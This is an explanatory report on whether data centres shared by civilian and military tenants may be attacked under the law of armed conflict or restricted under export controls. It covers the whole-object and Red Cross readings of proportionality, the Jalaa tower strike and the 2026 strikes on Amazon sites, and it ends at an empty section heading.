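# Partial exemptions from strikes and export controls for computing facilities shared by civilian and military users

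## Computing facilities with civilian and military users, and the rules that apply to them

A shared facility is a site that serves both civilian and military users. Power stations, refineries, ports and railway bridges have long done this. The same generator may light a hospital and a barracks. Data centres now do it too, because armed forces rent computing from companies that also host banks, shops and clinics. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs whether and how an enemy may attack such a site. Export controls govern whether it can obtain advanced chips, and on what terms. Both sets of rules became pressing for data centres in 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon sites in the Gulf in March and the United States extended its chip controls in November to computing that customers use remotely.

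### What a data centre contains

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings on one campus, full of networked computers called servers, which stand in racks in large rooms called data halls. Much of the rest of the site keeps the servers running. Transformers bring in power from the grid, batteries carry the load for the first moments of a power cut, diesel generators take over after that, and chillers, pumps and fans remove the heat. Servers belonging to different customers often share power and cooling, so a fire or a burst pipe can stop all of them. The largest sites are often the size of small cities, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Their operators prepared them for hackers and natural disasters but did not design them to withstand military attack.

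Sites that run artificial intelligence also use accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H100 that do many calculations in parallel. A computing cluster is a set of accelerator servers linked by a network fast enough for them to work on one job together. The same cluster can train a single model one month and answer requests from thousands of customers the next.

A customer that rents capacity in someone else's data centre is a tenant. Some tenants lease a locked room and install their own machines, while cloud tenants rent a share of the provider's machines. The US Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* (2023), which sets out what the Pentagon buys from cloud companies, describes the cloud arrangement. The provider pools its physical servers, uses software called a hypervisor to divide each one into several virtual machines, and reassigns hardware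 as demand changes. The customer generally does not know which machine it is on, although it may be able to specify a country or a particular data centre. A tenant that wants more separation can use a virtual enclave, a portion of the shared pool that software isolates from other tenants. A military tenant may therefore be separated from civilian tenants by physical walls or only by software.

Providers also spread their customers' work over several sites. Each availability zone has its own power supply and network backbone, and a region contains several zones, so systems can move to another zone when one fails. If a building is destroyed, customers who have arranged for copies elsewhere may keep their data, while others may lose it. The sites may also be outside the customer's own country. Israel's armed forces reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the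 Netherlands. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the March strikes, cites this case as evidence of how far militaries rely on commercial clouds.

### Why armed forces rent commercial computing

Drones, satellites and intercepted communications produce more data than analysts can read, and armed forces increasingly use AI to sort it. UNIDIR judges that only commercial cloud companies can currently manage computing on the scale this takes. Hardware is part of the reason. Just Security reports that Israel has argued that the big technology companies give it advanced processors and storage that state-owned data centres alone could not. Militaries also want computing close by when an operation depends on seconds, because data takes time to travel.

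The Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract is the clearest public example. In December 2022 the department chose Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as suppliers. According to its chief information officer, quoted in the department's own news report, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (Lopez, 2022), the contract was attractive because no existing Pentagon cloud covered unclassified, secret and top secret work together, from the continental United States to the "tactical edge", meaning troops in the field or a ship at sea. Buying directly from the four companies also removed the resellers.

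Another reason, according to the work statement, is that the department had been buying "one-off" clouds that did not connect with each other, and it wanted one environment for the whole organisation. It therefore asked for commercial parity, meaning the same hardware, services, interfaces and prices that each company offers its ordinary customers. It also asked for the ordinary cloud's resilience, so each supplier must provide at least three physical data centres that can operate independently. At least two of them must be 400 miles apart, on separate power grids and inside US customs territory. Every centre must be able to hand its work over to any other at the same classification level. Classified and unclassified data centres may share a location if the classified one meets the security rules for such facilities.

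The statement requires each supplier to report every month how much computing, storage and network traffic the department consumes, and what percentage that is of the company's total use and capacity. Suppliers must also break down the traffic figures by availability zone. The Pentagon and its suppliers can therefore measure the military share of use, at least for work under this contract. An enemy or a foreign regulator would not ordinarily see these figures.

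The four companies share a ceiling of $9 billion over a three-year base period and two optional years, according to the contract text that the Department of Defense (2024) released. MeriTalk's *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace* reports that the department had placed more than $3.9 billion in orders by June 2026. The Department of the Navy (2026) announced its own orders that month and said the benefits included a lower risk of network disruption and less dependence on any single point. Bidding opened in September on a successor contract, which MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract* values at up to $21.6 billion over ten years.

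None of this shows that a particular building is used for military work. The Pentagon generally requires its cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States or on Pentagon premises, unless an authorised official agrees otherwise. An Amazon data centre abroad may have no military tenant.

### Two meanings of "dual-use"

People commonly call shared facilities "dual-use", and the word causes trouble because it has a second, stricter meaning in another field.

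In the law of armed conflict, "dual-use" is only a description and "is not a legal term of art", according to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a primer on the strikes of 2026 in Russia, Ukraine and the Gulf. A bridge that carries army lorries and school buses is dual-use, but no treaty attaches consequences to the label. The bridge's legal status depends on whether it meets the definition of a military objective.

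In export control, "dual-use" refers to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications, which governments list and regulate separately from weapons. An item is classified by what it could do, regardless of who owns it. An H100 used only to render cartoons is still a dual-use item, while a bridge that carries army traffic is not subject to export controls. A data centre can be dual-use in one sense and not the other. For example, a cluster of controlled chips that serves only hospitals is a civilian object, although the chips themselves are dual-use goods.

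### The rules on attack

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its total or partial destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

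"Use" means what the object does now, and "purpose" means what the enemy intends to do with it later. These criteria matter most for a commercial data centre because, unlike a tank, it is not military by nature. A centre that processes intelligence or runs military AI systems plainly contributes to military action. According to the Just Security analysis of the Amazon strikes, a centre that only stores personnel files for park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers does not, even though the files belong to an arm of the military. The owner's military contract does not matter in itself, because the object under attack must serve the military or be intended to do so. The requirement that the advantage be "definite" excludes hypothetical or speculative advantages. The reference to circumstances at the time means that an object can become a military objective when an army moves in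 and return to civilian status when the army leaves for good.

*Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only against military objectives. Any object that is not a military objective is a civilian object, with no category in between. An attacker must judge each object separately, so military use of one power station does not make a country's whole electricity sector open to attack. If it is unclear whether an object that normally serves civilians is a military objective, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. *Military objectives*, published by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, lists this rule alongside the two tests for a military objective.

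*Proportionality* limits attacks on targets that have passed those tests. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths and injuries, and damage to civilian objects, would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The comparison is based on what the attacker could foresee beforehand, including indirect harm such as deaths in a hospital that loses power. It excludes mere inconvenience, such as a banking app that will not open.

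Both sides must take *precautions*, which are practical steps to limit harm to civilians. The attacker must do what is feasible to verify the target and must consider other weapons, timings and targets that would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians. The defender must do what is feasible to protect the civilians and civilian objects under its control. For computing, this can mean keeping military work out of data centres that civilians depend on.

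Several of the states most involved in recent strikes never joined Protocol I. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2024) counted 174 parties in June 2024, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but did not ratify, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. These states are instead bound by customary international law, the rules that states generally follow in practice and accept as legally binding. In its Law of War Manual, the US Department of Defense accepts the Article 52(2) definition of a military objective, and the ICRC regards that definition as customary in both civil wars and wars between states.

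Treaty law and customary law differ in places. The Protocol forbids reprisals (otherwise unlawful attacks meant to force an enemy back into compliance) against civilian objects, but the United States disputes that customary law does too. States that accept the same wording can also disagree about how it applies to a building with both civilian and military users.

### How an export control works

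An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain items abroad. A company shipping a rack of AI servers to an overseas data centre, for example, might need one. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls on dual-use items.

A company checking whether it needs a US export licence first finds the item's code in the regulations. Code 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The company then looks up the destination, because the same code may require a licence for one country and not for another. The regulations sort countries into groups for this purpose, and group D:5, which includes China, consists of countries under a US arms embargo. Sending the item on later from one foreign country to another can also require permission.

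The end user is the person or organisation that will use the item. The end user's ownership can matter as much as its location, since some rules apply to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in a restricted country, wherever the company itself is located. The end use is what the item is for. A prohibited end use can trigger a licence requirement for goods that could otherwise be exported without one, provided the seller has "knowledge" of it, which includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Both are harder to determine for a data centre, because the company that receives the servers is seldom the only one that uses them.

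If these facts mean that a licence is required, the seller applies for one, and the Bureau may approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. Some shipments qualify for standing exceptions. A validated end user, a foreign site or company that the government has approved in advance, can receive agreed items without a licence for each shipment.

For AI chips the regulations need a measure of computing power, and the American one is total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is

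TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation. The formula doubles MacTOPS because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs about 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 16,000. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual scores. The November 2026 rule, as the National Law Review (2026) summarises it, sets its threshold for remote access at 12,000,000 TPP, roughly 750 H100s. Because TPP measures only capacity, a chip has the same score whether it translates menus or sorts drone footage.

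### Partial exemption and full closure

A partial exemption spares the civilian part or civilian use of a shared facility while leaving the rest open to attack or export restriction. In war, it might mean striking only one building on a campus, or using a cyber operation to disable a military tenant's accounts while the other tenants keep working. In export control, it might mean granting a licence on condition that the data centre admits no military customers, or limiting how much computing any one customer can have.

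In a full closure, an attacker destroys or shuts down the whole site, or an exporting government denies it all controlled equipment, and civilian users lose service along with military users. The remaining option is to leave the whole site alone, including its military work.

Lawyers and officials have applied all of these rules to power stations, factories and ports. Computing differs because its military share can be a few racks in a hall or a few accounts on shared machines, and can move to another site within minutes. Is it possible in practice to exempt only part of a shared computing cluster, or must the whole site be destroyed, cut off or left alone?

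## The view that military use makes the whole facility a target

The United States and Israel interpret the law of war to mean that once an enemy's military use turns a building into a military objective, the whole building is one, including the walls, cooling plant and servers that only civilians use. In their view, a commander may choose to spare the civilian part but has no legal duty to count damage to it as civilian harm. Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar at the US Military Academy at West Point, writes in *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (2021) that many other armed forces take the same position or a slight variant. His article appeared on Articles of War, the academy's blog on the law of armed conflict, where much of this debate takes place.

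### Only two kinds of object

This view starts from the rule that every object is either civilian or a military objective, so a building that passes both parts of the test for a military objective stops being civilian. The US Department of Defense draws this conclusion in section 5.6.1.2 of its Law of War Manual, writing that if an object is a military objective, "it is not a civilian object" and an enemy may attack it. In section 5.6.4.2 it adds that "objects that contain military objectives are military objectives". Mark Lattimer, who directs the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, quotes both passages in *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (Articles of War, 2026), an essay critical of how states use them.

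For computing, the most important part of this view is that an object containing a military objective is itself a military objective. A rack of servers that sorts drone footage for an army can be a military objective. If it is, so are the hall and the building that contain it, even if 95 per cent of the building's machines serve shops and clinics. Schmitt writes in his Just Security primer that the extent of civilian use has no bearing on an object's status. A power plant that supplies a command post qualifies as a military objective even when civilians consume nearly all of its output.

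On this view, military use makes a whole structure a target, but not the separate structures around it. Schmitt gives the example of a fuel depot where only some tanks hold military fuel. The other tanks remain civilian, whatever the site as a whole is called. Two buildings joined by a tunnel or covered walkway also generally count as separate objects. If a military tenant uses one of eight separate halls on a data centre campus, the other seven therefore remain civilian even on the strictest version of this view, provided the tenant's work stays in that hall. The view rules out partial exemptions within a building, but requires something similar for a campus with several buildings.

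### What drops out of the proportionality comparison

If a building is a military objective, an attacker does not have to weigh damage to it under the proportionality rule, which covers only harm to civilians and civilian objects. The duty to take precautions against incidental damage has the same limit, so it does not protect the building either.

Suppose an army rents 20 of the 1,000 servers in a hall, and an attacker expects a missile to burn the whole hall. On this view, the attacker gives no weight to the loss of the 980 civilian servers. The attacker must still count harm to the technicians on shift, damage to a clinic next door and the deaths of any patients who will foreseeably die because a hospital's systems fail. Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt reach this result in their Just Security analysis of the Amazon strikes. If the centres were doing work for Iran's enemies, an attack on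 them would be lawful on this view however many purely civilian servers it destroyed, as long as the harm to people and other property was not excessive.

The rule suits explosives because a missile is unlikely to destroy one server and leave its neighbours working, especially since fire spreads. Several holders of the view limit it to objects that an attacker cannot divide. Denmark's 2020 military manual, which Schmitt quotes, leaves the civilian share out of the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage if the object is "effectively indivisible". Danish forces must still count that share when it is of particular and direct importance to civilians. Israeli military lawyers told Schmitt that their forces try to spare the parts of a building that the enemy is not using, and sometimes call off an attack. Schmitt classes these restraints as policy, which a government can change without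 breaking the law.

Israel accepts that damage to civilian property inside a targeted building, such as furniture, counts as collateral damage. This concession could matter for data centres, depending on whether servers are treated as contents or as part of the building. Klonowska and Schmitt treat servers as part of the military objective because they are probably fixed to the building and networked with each other. That reasoning fits a cloud provider's shared machines better than servers a bank has installed in a locked room it leases, which seem much more like furniture.

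Supporters of this view also argue that if civilian servers counted against an attack, an army could protect its computing by housing it alongside the servers of banks and clinics, and the data centres with the most civilian users would be the safest for military work. Schmitt raises this problem for buildings in general. He also concedes that a minor military use can expose a large civilian building to destruction without anyone having to weigh the loss. For that reason, the Red Cross would count damage to the civilian part, even though it agrees that the building is a military objective.

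### The Jalaa tower

Israel relied on the whole-object reading after 15 May 2021, when its air force destroyed Al-Jalaa Tower, a 12-storey building in Gaza that housed the Associated Press, Al Jazeera and private flats. According to Schmitt's *Legal Protection of the Media in Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2021), the Israeli military telephoned the occupants and gave them an hour to leave, and the strike killed nobody. Israel said that Hamas gathered intelligence and made weapons there. DW's *Israel claims Hamas was using AP building to jam Iron Dome* reports that the military also said it had designed the strike to collapse the building, to be sure of destroying equipment for disrupting Israel's missile defences. The Associated Press replied that it had not yet received evidence.

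Israel's legal argument, as Lattimer summarises it, was that Hamas's use of part of the tower made the whole structure a military objective and took the civilian offices out of the proportionality analysis. Israel also said that Hamas occupied several floors and that "it was impossible only to take down those floors". If that is true, the tower was a single target even for Schmitt, who would treat floors as separate objects when an attacker can identify and hit them separately. Otherwise, Israel's defence depends entirely on the legal argument.

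Human Rights Watch (2021) doubted the factual claim, because Israeli forces had previously shown they could strike specific floors. Schmitt saw no sign that Israel knew which parts of the tower Hamas was using or had a weapon that could disable only those parts. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the underlying intelligence.

In Just Security's *The IDF's Unlawful Attack on Al Jalaa Tower*, law professor Adil Haque argued that the tower was no longer a military objective when the bombs fell, since Hamas had used the warning to leave, and that the damage was excessive compared with the value of any equipment that remained. The Israeli military acknowledged that Hamas and Islamic Jihad had removed items during the hour of warning. Brian Cox, another law professor, defended the strike, citing Israeli statements that Hamas could not move all of its electronics in time and the chance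 that it would return. But Cox agreed with Haque that an attacker may not disregard the civilian parts of a building, so his defense of the strike does not depend on the whole-object reading. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, two Israeli law professors, describe this exchange in Articles of War's *Israel, IHL, and the Al-Jalaa Tower* (2021).

Haque's objection would be stronger against a strike on a data centre. A military tenant with backups elsewhere could move its work to another site during an hour's warning, leaving the building to its civilian customers. The attacker would then have to justify the strike by the computing capacity it destroyed or by the likelihood that the tenant would return.

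### Military use that has not started

The "purpose" criterion, which concerns future use, allows an attack before an army moves in. The US Navy's commentary on its own handbook gives the example of a civilian airport, whose runways could become military objectives if attacks have made the military runways unusable, because the enemy may need them immediately. Casey Biggerstaff, a US Army officer who teaches law at West Point, cites the example in *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (Articles of War, 2026).

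Lawyers disagree about how sure an attacker must be that the enemy will put an object to military use. The Department of Defense's manual refers to "intended or possible use in the future", and almost any computer has a possible military use. Schmitt defends a stricter standard, taken from an International Law Association study group on which he served. It requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object militarily, not merely that it could.

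In *Dual-Purpose Objects* (Articles of War, 2026), West Point law professors Ronald Alcala, a US Army colonel, and Hitoshi Nasu apply the purpose test to computing. They divide a data centre into its buildings and support systems, its servers and network equipment, and its data and applications, and say an attacker must assess each. The buildings and cooling systems are unlikely to be military by nature or location. If they become targets, it is usually because of what the machines inside do, or what the attacker expects them to do.

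On this argument, computers can qualify as targets before any armed force has used them. If the enemy's military owns them, or has a contract that provides for their military use, that can be enough to show intended future use. Computers can also qualify because of their capability. Alcala and Nasu write that an attacker may judge specialised computers with exceptionally high processing power to be an alternative source of computing for real-time battlefield simulations. Their example is El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that the United States relies on to simulate nuclear weapons.

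El Capitan is a weak example here because it is a government machine that already has a military job. It shows that such computers are valuable to a state at war, which few people would dispute, but not that a state will take over a privately owned cluster that rents its chips to film studios. Under Schmitt's standard, that cluster would remain civilian however many H100s it held. The runway example suggests that the argument from capability would be persuasive if the enemy had lost its own computing and one particular commercial cluster were the obvious replacement.

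Alcala and Nasu accept several limits. They reject any presumption that data centres are targetable, and they require a commander to judge in good faith that the particular object contributes to military action and that destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Even a very valuable server may fail the second condition if the enemy has several alternatives, such as other servers that hold the same satellite images.

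Klonowska and Schmitt disagree with Alcala and Nasu about redundancy. In their view, destroying one of several copies still offers a definite military advantage, though a small one, and its size matters later, when the attacker weighs proportionality. The difference is important for cloud computing because capacity there is fungible, meaning users can easily move it from one job or site to another. Alcala and Nasu think fungibility can mean that a site is not a military objective at all, while Klonowska and Schmitt think it only reduces the advantage that the attacker weighs against civilian harm. If the attacker also doesn't count the loss of the civilian servers as civilian harm, a small advantage may be enough to justify destroying them.

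### Industries that sustain a war

The United States also takes a broad view of what contributes to military action. Section 5.6.6.2 of the manual counts contributions to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability as well as its capability to fight. *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War*, a 2025 Yale Law Journal article by Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, lists power stations, oil refineries, fuel distribution and banks among the objects that the United States has treated as targets on this ground.

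Almost everyone agrees that a refinery that fuels tanks and a power station that supplies a command post are military objectives. The dispute is about objects that help the enemy only by earning money, such as an export terminal whose profits pay for the army. Supporters of the American position, which treats such objects as lawful targets, cite the Union's destruction of cotton in the American Civil War, because cotton was the Confederacy's main export and paid for its weapons. They can also cite the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled in 2005 that an attack on a power station was lawful, partly because of the station's economic importance.

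Biggerstaff argues that the United States applies the ordinary two-part test to each object and asks whether an attacker can trace the money to military operations, and that critics misread this position as a licence to attack whole economies. He quotes a former general counsel of the Department of Defense, who accepted that each further link in the chain makes the advantage less certain. Biggerstaff considers Russian oil a plausible case, since the head of Ukraine's security service has said that oil extraction and refining provide about 90 per cent of Russia's defence budget. Even so, he thinks that whether attacks on facilities used mainly for export are lawful is too close to judge from public information, and that attacking a facility solely for its importance to the Russian economy would probably be unlawful.

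The Red Cross rejects the whole approach. It says that the drafters of Article 52 deliberately excluded indirect contributions, and that including them would make the distinction between civilian and military objects meaningless. Most states and specialists agree. The groups of experts who wrote manuals on war at sea, in the air and in cyberspace all considered and rejected the American position. New Zealand's manual had accepted attacks on some economic targets, but the 2017 edition dropped that paragraph. Hathaway and colleagues studied how the policy worked in practice in American strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, and concluded that attacks on oil sites, banks and factories had crippled whole communities as well as ISIS.

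The American position could in principle make a data centre a target even if it has no military tenant, since a cloud business earns money and keeps banks and tax offices running. Biggerstaff's requirement to trace the money would make such a strike hard to justify. Thousands of customers pay fees to a company, often a foreign one, and the host government receives only some tax, which it may spend on anything. The power station that supplies the data centre is more exposed to attack, because it may also supply a base.

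### Contracts, doubt and the commander's own risk

The most common argument for treating a commercial data centre as a target is that its owner works for the enemy's military. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that a military contract does not matter in itself, and Alcala and Nasu argue that a contract can show intended use. These views are compatible because they concern different kinds of contract. A lease on particular racks in a Bahrain data centre would be evidence that the military intends to use that building, but the Pentagon's JWCC agreement alone would not be.

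According to The Intercept, Microsoft reserves two of its American cloud regions, with data centres in Iowa and Virginia, for the Department of Defense. Those sites are easy to classify because they are not shared. Sites that have trained models for military use are harder to classify. Klonowska and Schmitt write that a data centre does not become a target because someone trained a model there before the military deployed it. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard, told The Intercept that a site still training a model in military use, for example to recognise objects better, could be a target.

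The United States now accepts the presumption that an object is civilian when its status is in doubt. The Department of Defense's law of war manual used to deny that any such legal presumption existed, but the department revised the passage in 2023, as it announced in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*.

This presumption protects data centres more than bridges, because anyone can see what crosses a bridge. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque even to the companies that run it. An attacker may not strike a data centre to find out who uses it. Iranian state television gave roughly that reason for the March attacks, and Klonowska and Schmitt reply that an attacker must establish the military use first. The whole-object reading therefore helps an attacker only after it has established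 military use, which may be the hardest step.

Lattimer's objection concerns commanders' criminal liability after an attack. He points out that an attack can have more than one purpose, and that a lawful purpose does not necessarily excuse an unlawful one. The International Criminal Court has held that prosecutors can prove the crime of attacking civilians even if the same operation also aimed at a legitimate military objective. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that judges may infer from some apparently disproportionate attacks that civilians were the real target.

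If a government labels a whole category of infrastructure "dual-use" and stops assessing the damage to its civilian functions, its commanders will have no proportionality assessment to produce when a court asks why so many civilians lost power or water. Lattimer argues that judges may then treat the campaign as an attack on civilians. He cites the International Criminal Court's arrest warrants for senior Russian officials over strikes on Ukraine's electricity supply, which allege both attacks on civilian objects and excessive harm.

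In his discussion of Jalaa, Schmitt replies that attackers often have several motives, and that a secondary one does not make an attack on a genuine military objective unlawful. That is a good defence of a single strike on a data centre that the attacker knows is processing targeting data. It would be much less convincing for a campaign against a published list like the one Iran's Tasnim news agency issued in March, which named dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and others as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure".

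Shany and Cohen propose a way to judge whether the lawful justification for a strike is a pretext. They would first check whether the justification is credible on its facts, and then ask how much the target mattered to the military campaign. The smaller the military advantage, the more likely the justification is a pretext. A strike that burns 980 civilian servers to disable 20 military ones, whose work has already moved to another site, would bring little military advantage and so look more like a pretext, even if the law gave no weight to the loss of the civilian servers.

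## The view that civilian parts keep their protection

The International Committee of the Red Cross agrees with the United States and Israel that military use can turn a shared building into a lawful target, but disagrees with them about the parts that serve only civilians. It holds that an attacker must count damage to those parts as civilian harm when judging proportionality, and must take feasible precautions to spare them. Klonowska and Schmitt, in their Just Security analysis of the Amazon strikes, call this position widely accepted.

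The International Committee of the Red Cross applied this view to computing in *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (July 2026), a working paper for governments that discuss cyber security at the United Nations. It covers data centres whose owners also sell services to armed forces. The paper states that even if such a site, or part of it, becomes a military objective, the attacker must assess every reasonably foreseeable effect on civilians, including harm to people who rely on the site for essential services. According to ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), the more civilians depend on a data centre, the more seriously an attacker must look for less harmful alternatives.

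Suppose fighters store weapons in one flat of a thirty-flat building. On the American and Israeli reading, the attacker counts the residents who may die but not the loss of the building. Hathaway and colleagues, who use this example in their Yale Law Journal article, want the other twenty-nine homes to count too. Schmitt, as in the case of the Jalaa tower, would protect those homes only if the attacker could identify and hit the one flat separately. The Red Cross also counts them, even if the attacker could not do so.

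The treaty requires attackers to weigh civilian deaths, injuries and "damage to civilian objects", and opponents of this approach argue that a flat inside a military objective is not a civilian object. Hathaway and colleagues propose counting the harm civilians suffer when they lose the use of the building, which avoids treating each flat as a separate object. But the treaty does not list lost use either. They consider their proposal the best reading of existing law, and accept that influential states disagree and that governments and the Red Cross therefore need to clarify the point.

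### What an attacker of a data centre would have to do

If an attacker has reliable evidence that an army runs targeting software in a commercial data centre, the building is a military objective. Under the Red Cross approach, the attacker must still do further work before striking it.

The attacker first has to find out which machines are civilian. For Klonowska and Schmitt, the servers that count are those the attacker can tell do nothing but civilian work. By that test, a bank with its own machines in a locked room is better protected than a clinic that rents virtual machines. On a cloud provider's pooled hardware, one server may run the clinic's booking system in the morning and the army's software in the afternoon, so an attacker could identify very few servers as solely civilian. Data centre operators also seldom reveal which services they host, and the assessment would leave out any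 civilian server that the attacker could not identify.

The attacker must then consider whether a less destructive method would achieve the same military result. A cyber operation might block the army's access to its data or disable particular servers. If the attacker can limit a strike to the area that holds the military servers, it must do so. These duties extend only to what is feasible, so an attacker with no way into the provider's network is not required to use a cyber operation.

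Fire often makes a partial strike impossible too. The Iranian drones that hit Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates started fires and cut the power, and the firefighting caused further damage. Where a partial strike is impossible, the attacker may still consider hitting the whole building, but must count every identifiable civilian server in it as an expected loss.

One attack can also damage separate buildings that share a power grid. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for UNIDIR, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) imagine malware aimed at the control system of a grid that supplies two data centres. One runs weapons and combat simulations for an army, and the other holds social security data. The malware would probably make both centres' own power systems fail and start fires that could destroy the buildings. The second centre is a civilian object on every view,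 so the attacker must weigh its loss, even though the attack uses no explosives.

Another option is to disable a site temporarily. Hathaway and colleagues describe bombs that short-circuit electrical equipment without destroying the power station, which American forces used in Iraq in 1991 and NATO used in Serbia in 1999. They argue that armed forces have had little incentive to develop more such weapons, and that counting long-term civilian harm would provide one. Such a weapon would spare a data centre's servers, but every tenant would lose service once the backup generators ran out of fuel.

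Finally, the attacker weighs the expected harm against the military advantage. The harm includes physical damage to civilian servers and any foreseeable deaths or injuries elsewhere, for example if a hospital loses a system that its patients need. Even the American manual, which excludes remote economic effects, counts the loss of power at a hospital connected to a bombed power station. Critics of a wider duty say that a commander can't know whether the hospital has generators or how many of its patients are in danger. Hathaway and colleagues reply that past wars have made such effects more predictable, that armed forces plan many of these strikes well in advance, and that they already model blast damage to neighbouring buildings. This is a good answer for power stations, which armed forces have bombed for decades, but there is much less experience of what happens to patients when an enemy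 destroys a cloud region.

Klonowska and Schmitt see little military advantage in destroying one of several copies of a file, but they think that damaging a centre with advanced chips that train and run military AI could bring a considerable advantage. An attack on an AI cluster is therefore easier to justify than one on a storage site with the same number of civilian customers. UNIDIR rejects part of this reasoning and says that an attacker must assess the advantage without regard to backups, which would make attacks on storage sites easier to justify too.

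### Whether lost data and lost services count

Most of the civilian harm from an attack on a data centre comes from lost data and interrupted services. A provider can replace a burnt server, but a clinic may never recover its patient records, and a city may go for weeks without its payment system. Governments disagree about whether these losses count as civilian harm under the law.

One dispute is whether data counts as a civilian "object", which the law protects. Israel and Denmark say it does not, because the word has traditionally meant things that people can see and touch. They accept that an operation against data can still be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things. Those who disagree answer that an attacker can alter or destroy data, so it deserves the same protection as other things that an attacker can destroy. The Red Cross concedes that the question is unresolved,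 but argues that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical files, tax records and election lists, would leave a large gap in protection.

The other dispute is about loss of function. Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, and the rules on proportionality and precautions apply only to attacks. On the narrow reading, a cyber operation is an attack only if someone can reasonably expect it to cause death, injury or physical damage. On the broad reading, disabling a system is enough. Biggio and Kastelic compared the positions that governments had published:

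| Question | States that addressed it | Narrow reading | Broad reading | No clear position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can disabling a system without physical damage be an attack? | 24 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Is data an object? | 11 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The broad reading has the most support on both questions, but most governments have not stated a position, so the count is weak evidence of customary law. States in the same column also differ. Israel counts loss of function only when it is a step towards physical damage, as when a power cut at a military airfield is expected to make an aircraft crash. At the other end, one government treats an operation as an attack whenever a system stops providing its service, even if the loss is temporary and reversible.

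Under the narrow reading of "attack", the cyber operation that the Red Cross would want an attacker to consider instead of a missile may not count as an attack. An army could then disable a whole data centre, including the part that serves clinics, without having to weigh the harm to civilians. It would still have to direct the operation at a military objective and take constant care to spare civilians, but those duties are much less specific than the rules on attacks.

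A missile strike is an attack under either reading, but according to Klonowska and Schmitt, it is unsettled whether an attacker must ever count non-physical effects such as loss of function. They cite the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study by international experts of how the law applies to cyber operations. Inconvenience does not count, but if a benefits system fails for a month and someone goes hungry or falls ill as a result, that harm does. If no one does, the law is unclear. ICRC's *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026) gives the argument for counting more non-physical effects. Government, finance and humanitarian aid now depend on data, so deleting it or locking people out can disrupt essential services immediately.

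If data were treated as an object, military data could be a target in its own right, and UNIDIR notes that an attacker might try to reach it by destroying part of the infrastructure that holds it. But this treatment would also allow the narrowest partial exemption. An attacker could lawfully delete an army's files but would have to leave a hospital's files on the same disk alone. If data is not an object, the smallest thing in a data centre that the law can protect is the server.

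### Why the civilian parts are not immune

In the earlier example, an army rents 20 of the 1,000 servers in a hall, and a missile would burn them all. On the Red Cross view, the attacker must weigh the loss of the other 980. If the army's servers hold only copies of files kept elsewhere, destroying them achieves little, and the civilian loss could well be excessive. If they are directing drones in an ongoing offensive, a commander could reasonably accept the loss. The law gives no formula for weighing servers against military advantage, so two honest commanders could reach different answers.

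This flexibility partly answers the objection that the Red Cross approach rewards armies for hiding among civilians. An army that moves its targeting software into a data centre full of clinics makes an attack harder to justify, but not always unlawful. The approach also does less for civilians than it first appears to. Both readings already count physical harm to people and to other property, so if lost data and services don't count, the two differ only over the value of 980 machines.

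The Yugoslavia tribunal considered the loss of civilian use in a case about the Old Bridge at Mostar, which Croatian forces destroyed during the war in Bosnia. As Hathaway and colleagues recount, the trial judges accepted in 2013 that the bridge was a military objective, but found its destruction disproportionate because it left Muslim residents on one side of the river almost completely isolated and unable to get food or medical supplies. In 2017 the appeals judges reversed the decision, finding that military necessity justified the attack. Critics say the appeals judges did not properly address proportionality, but the case is still an uncertain precedent for anyone arguing that an attacker must count the loss of a civilian service.

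### What American strike reports recorded

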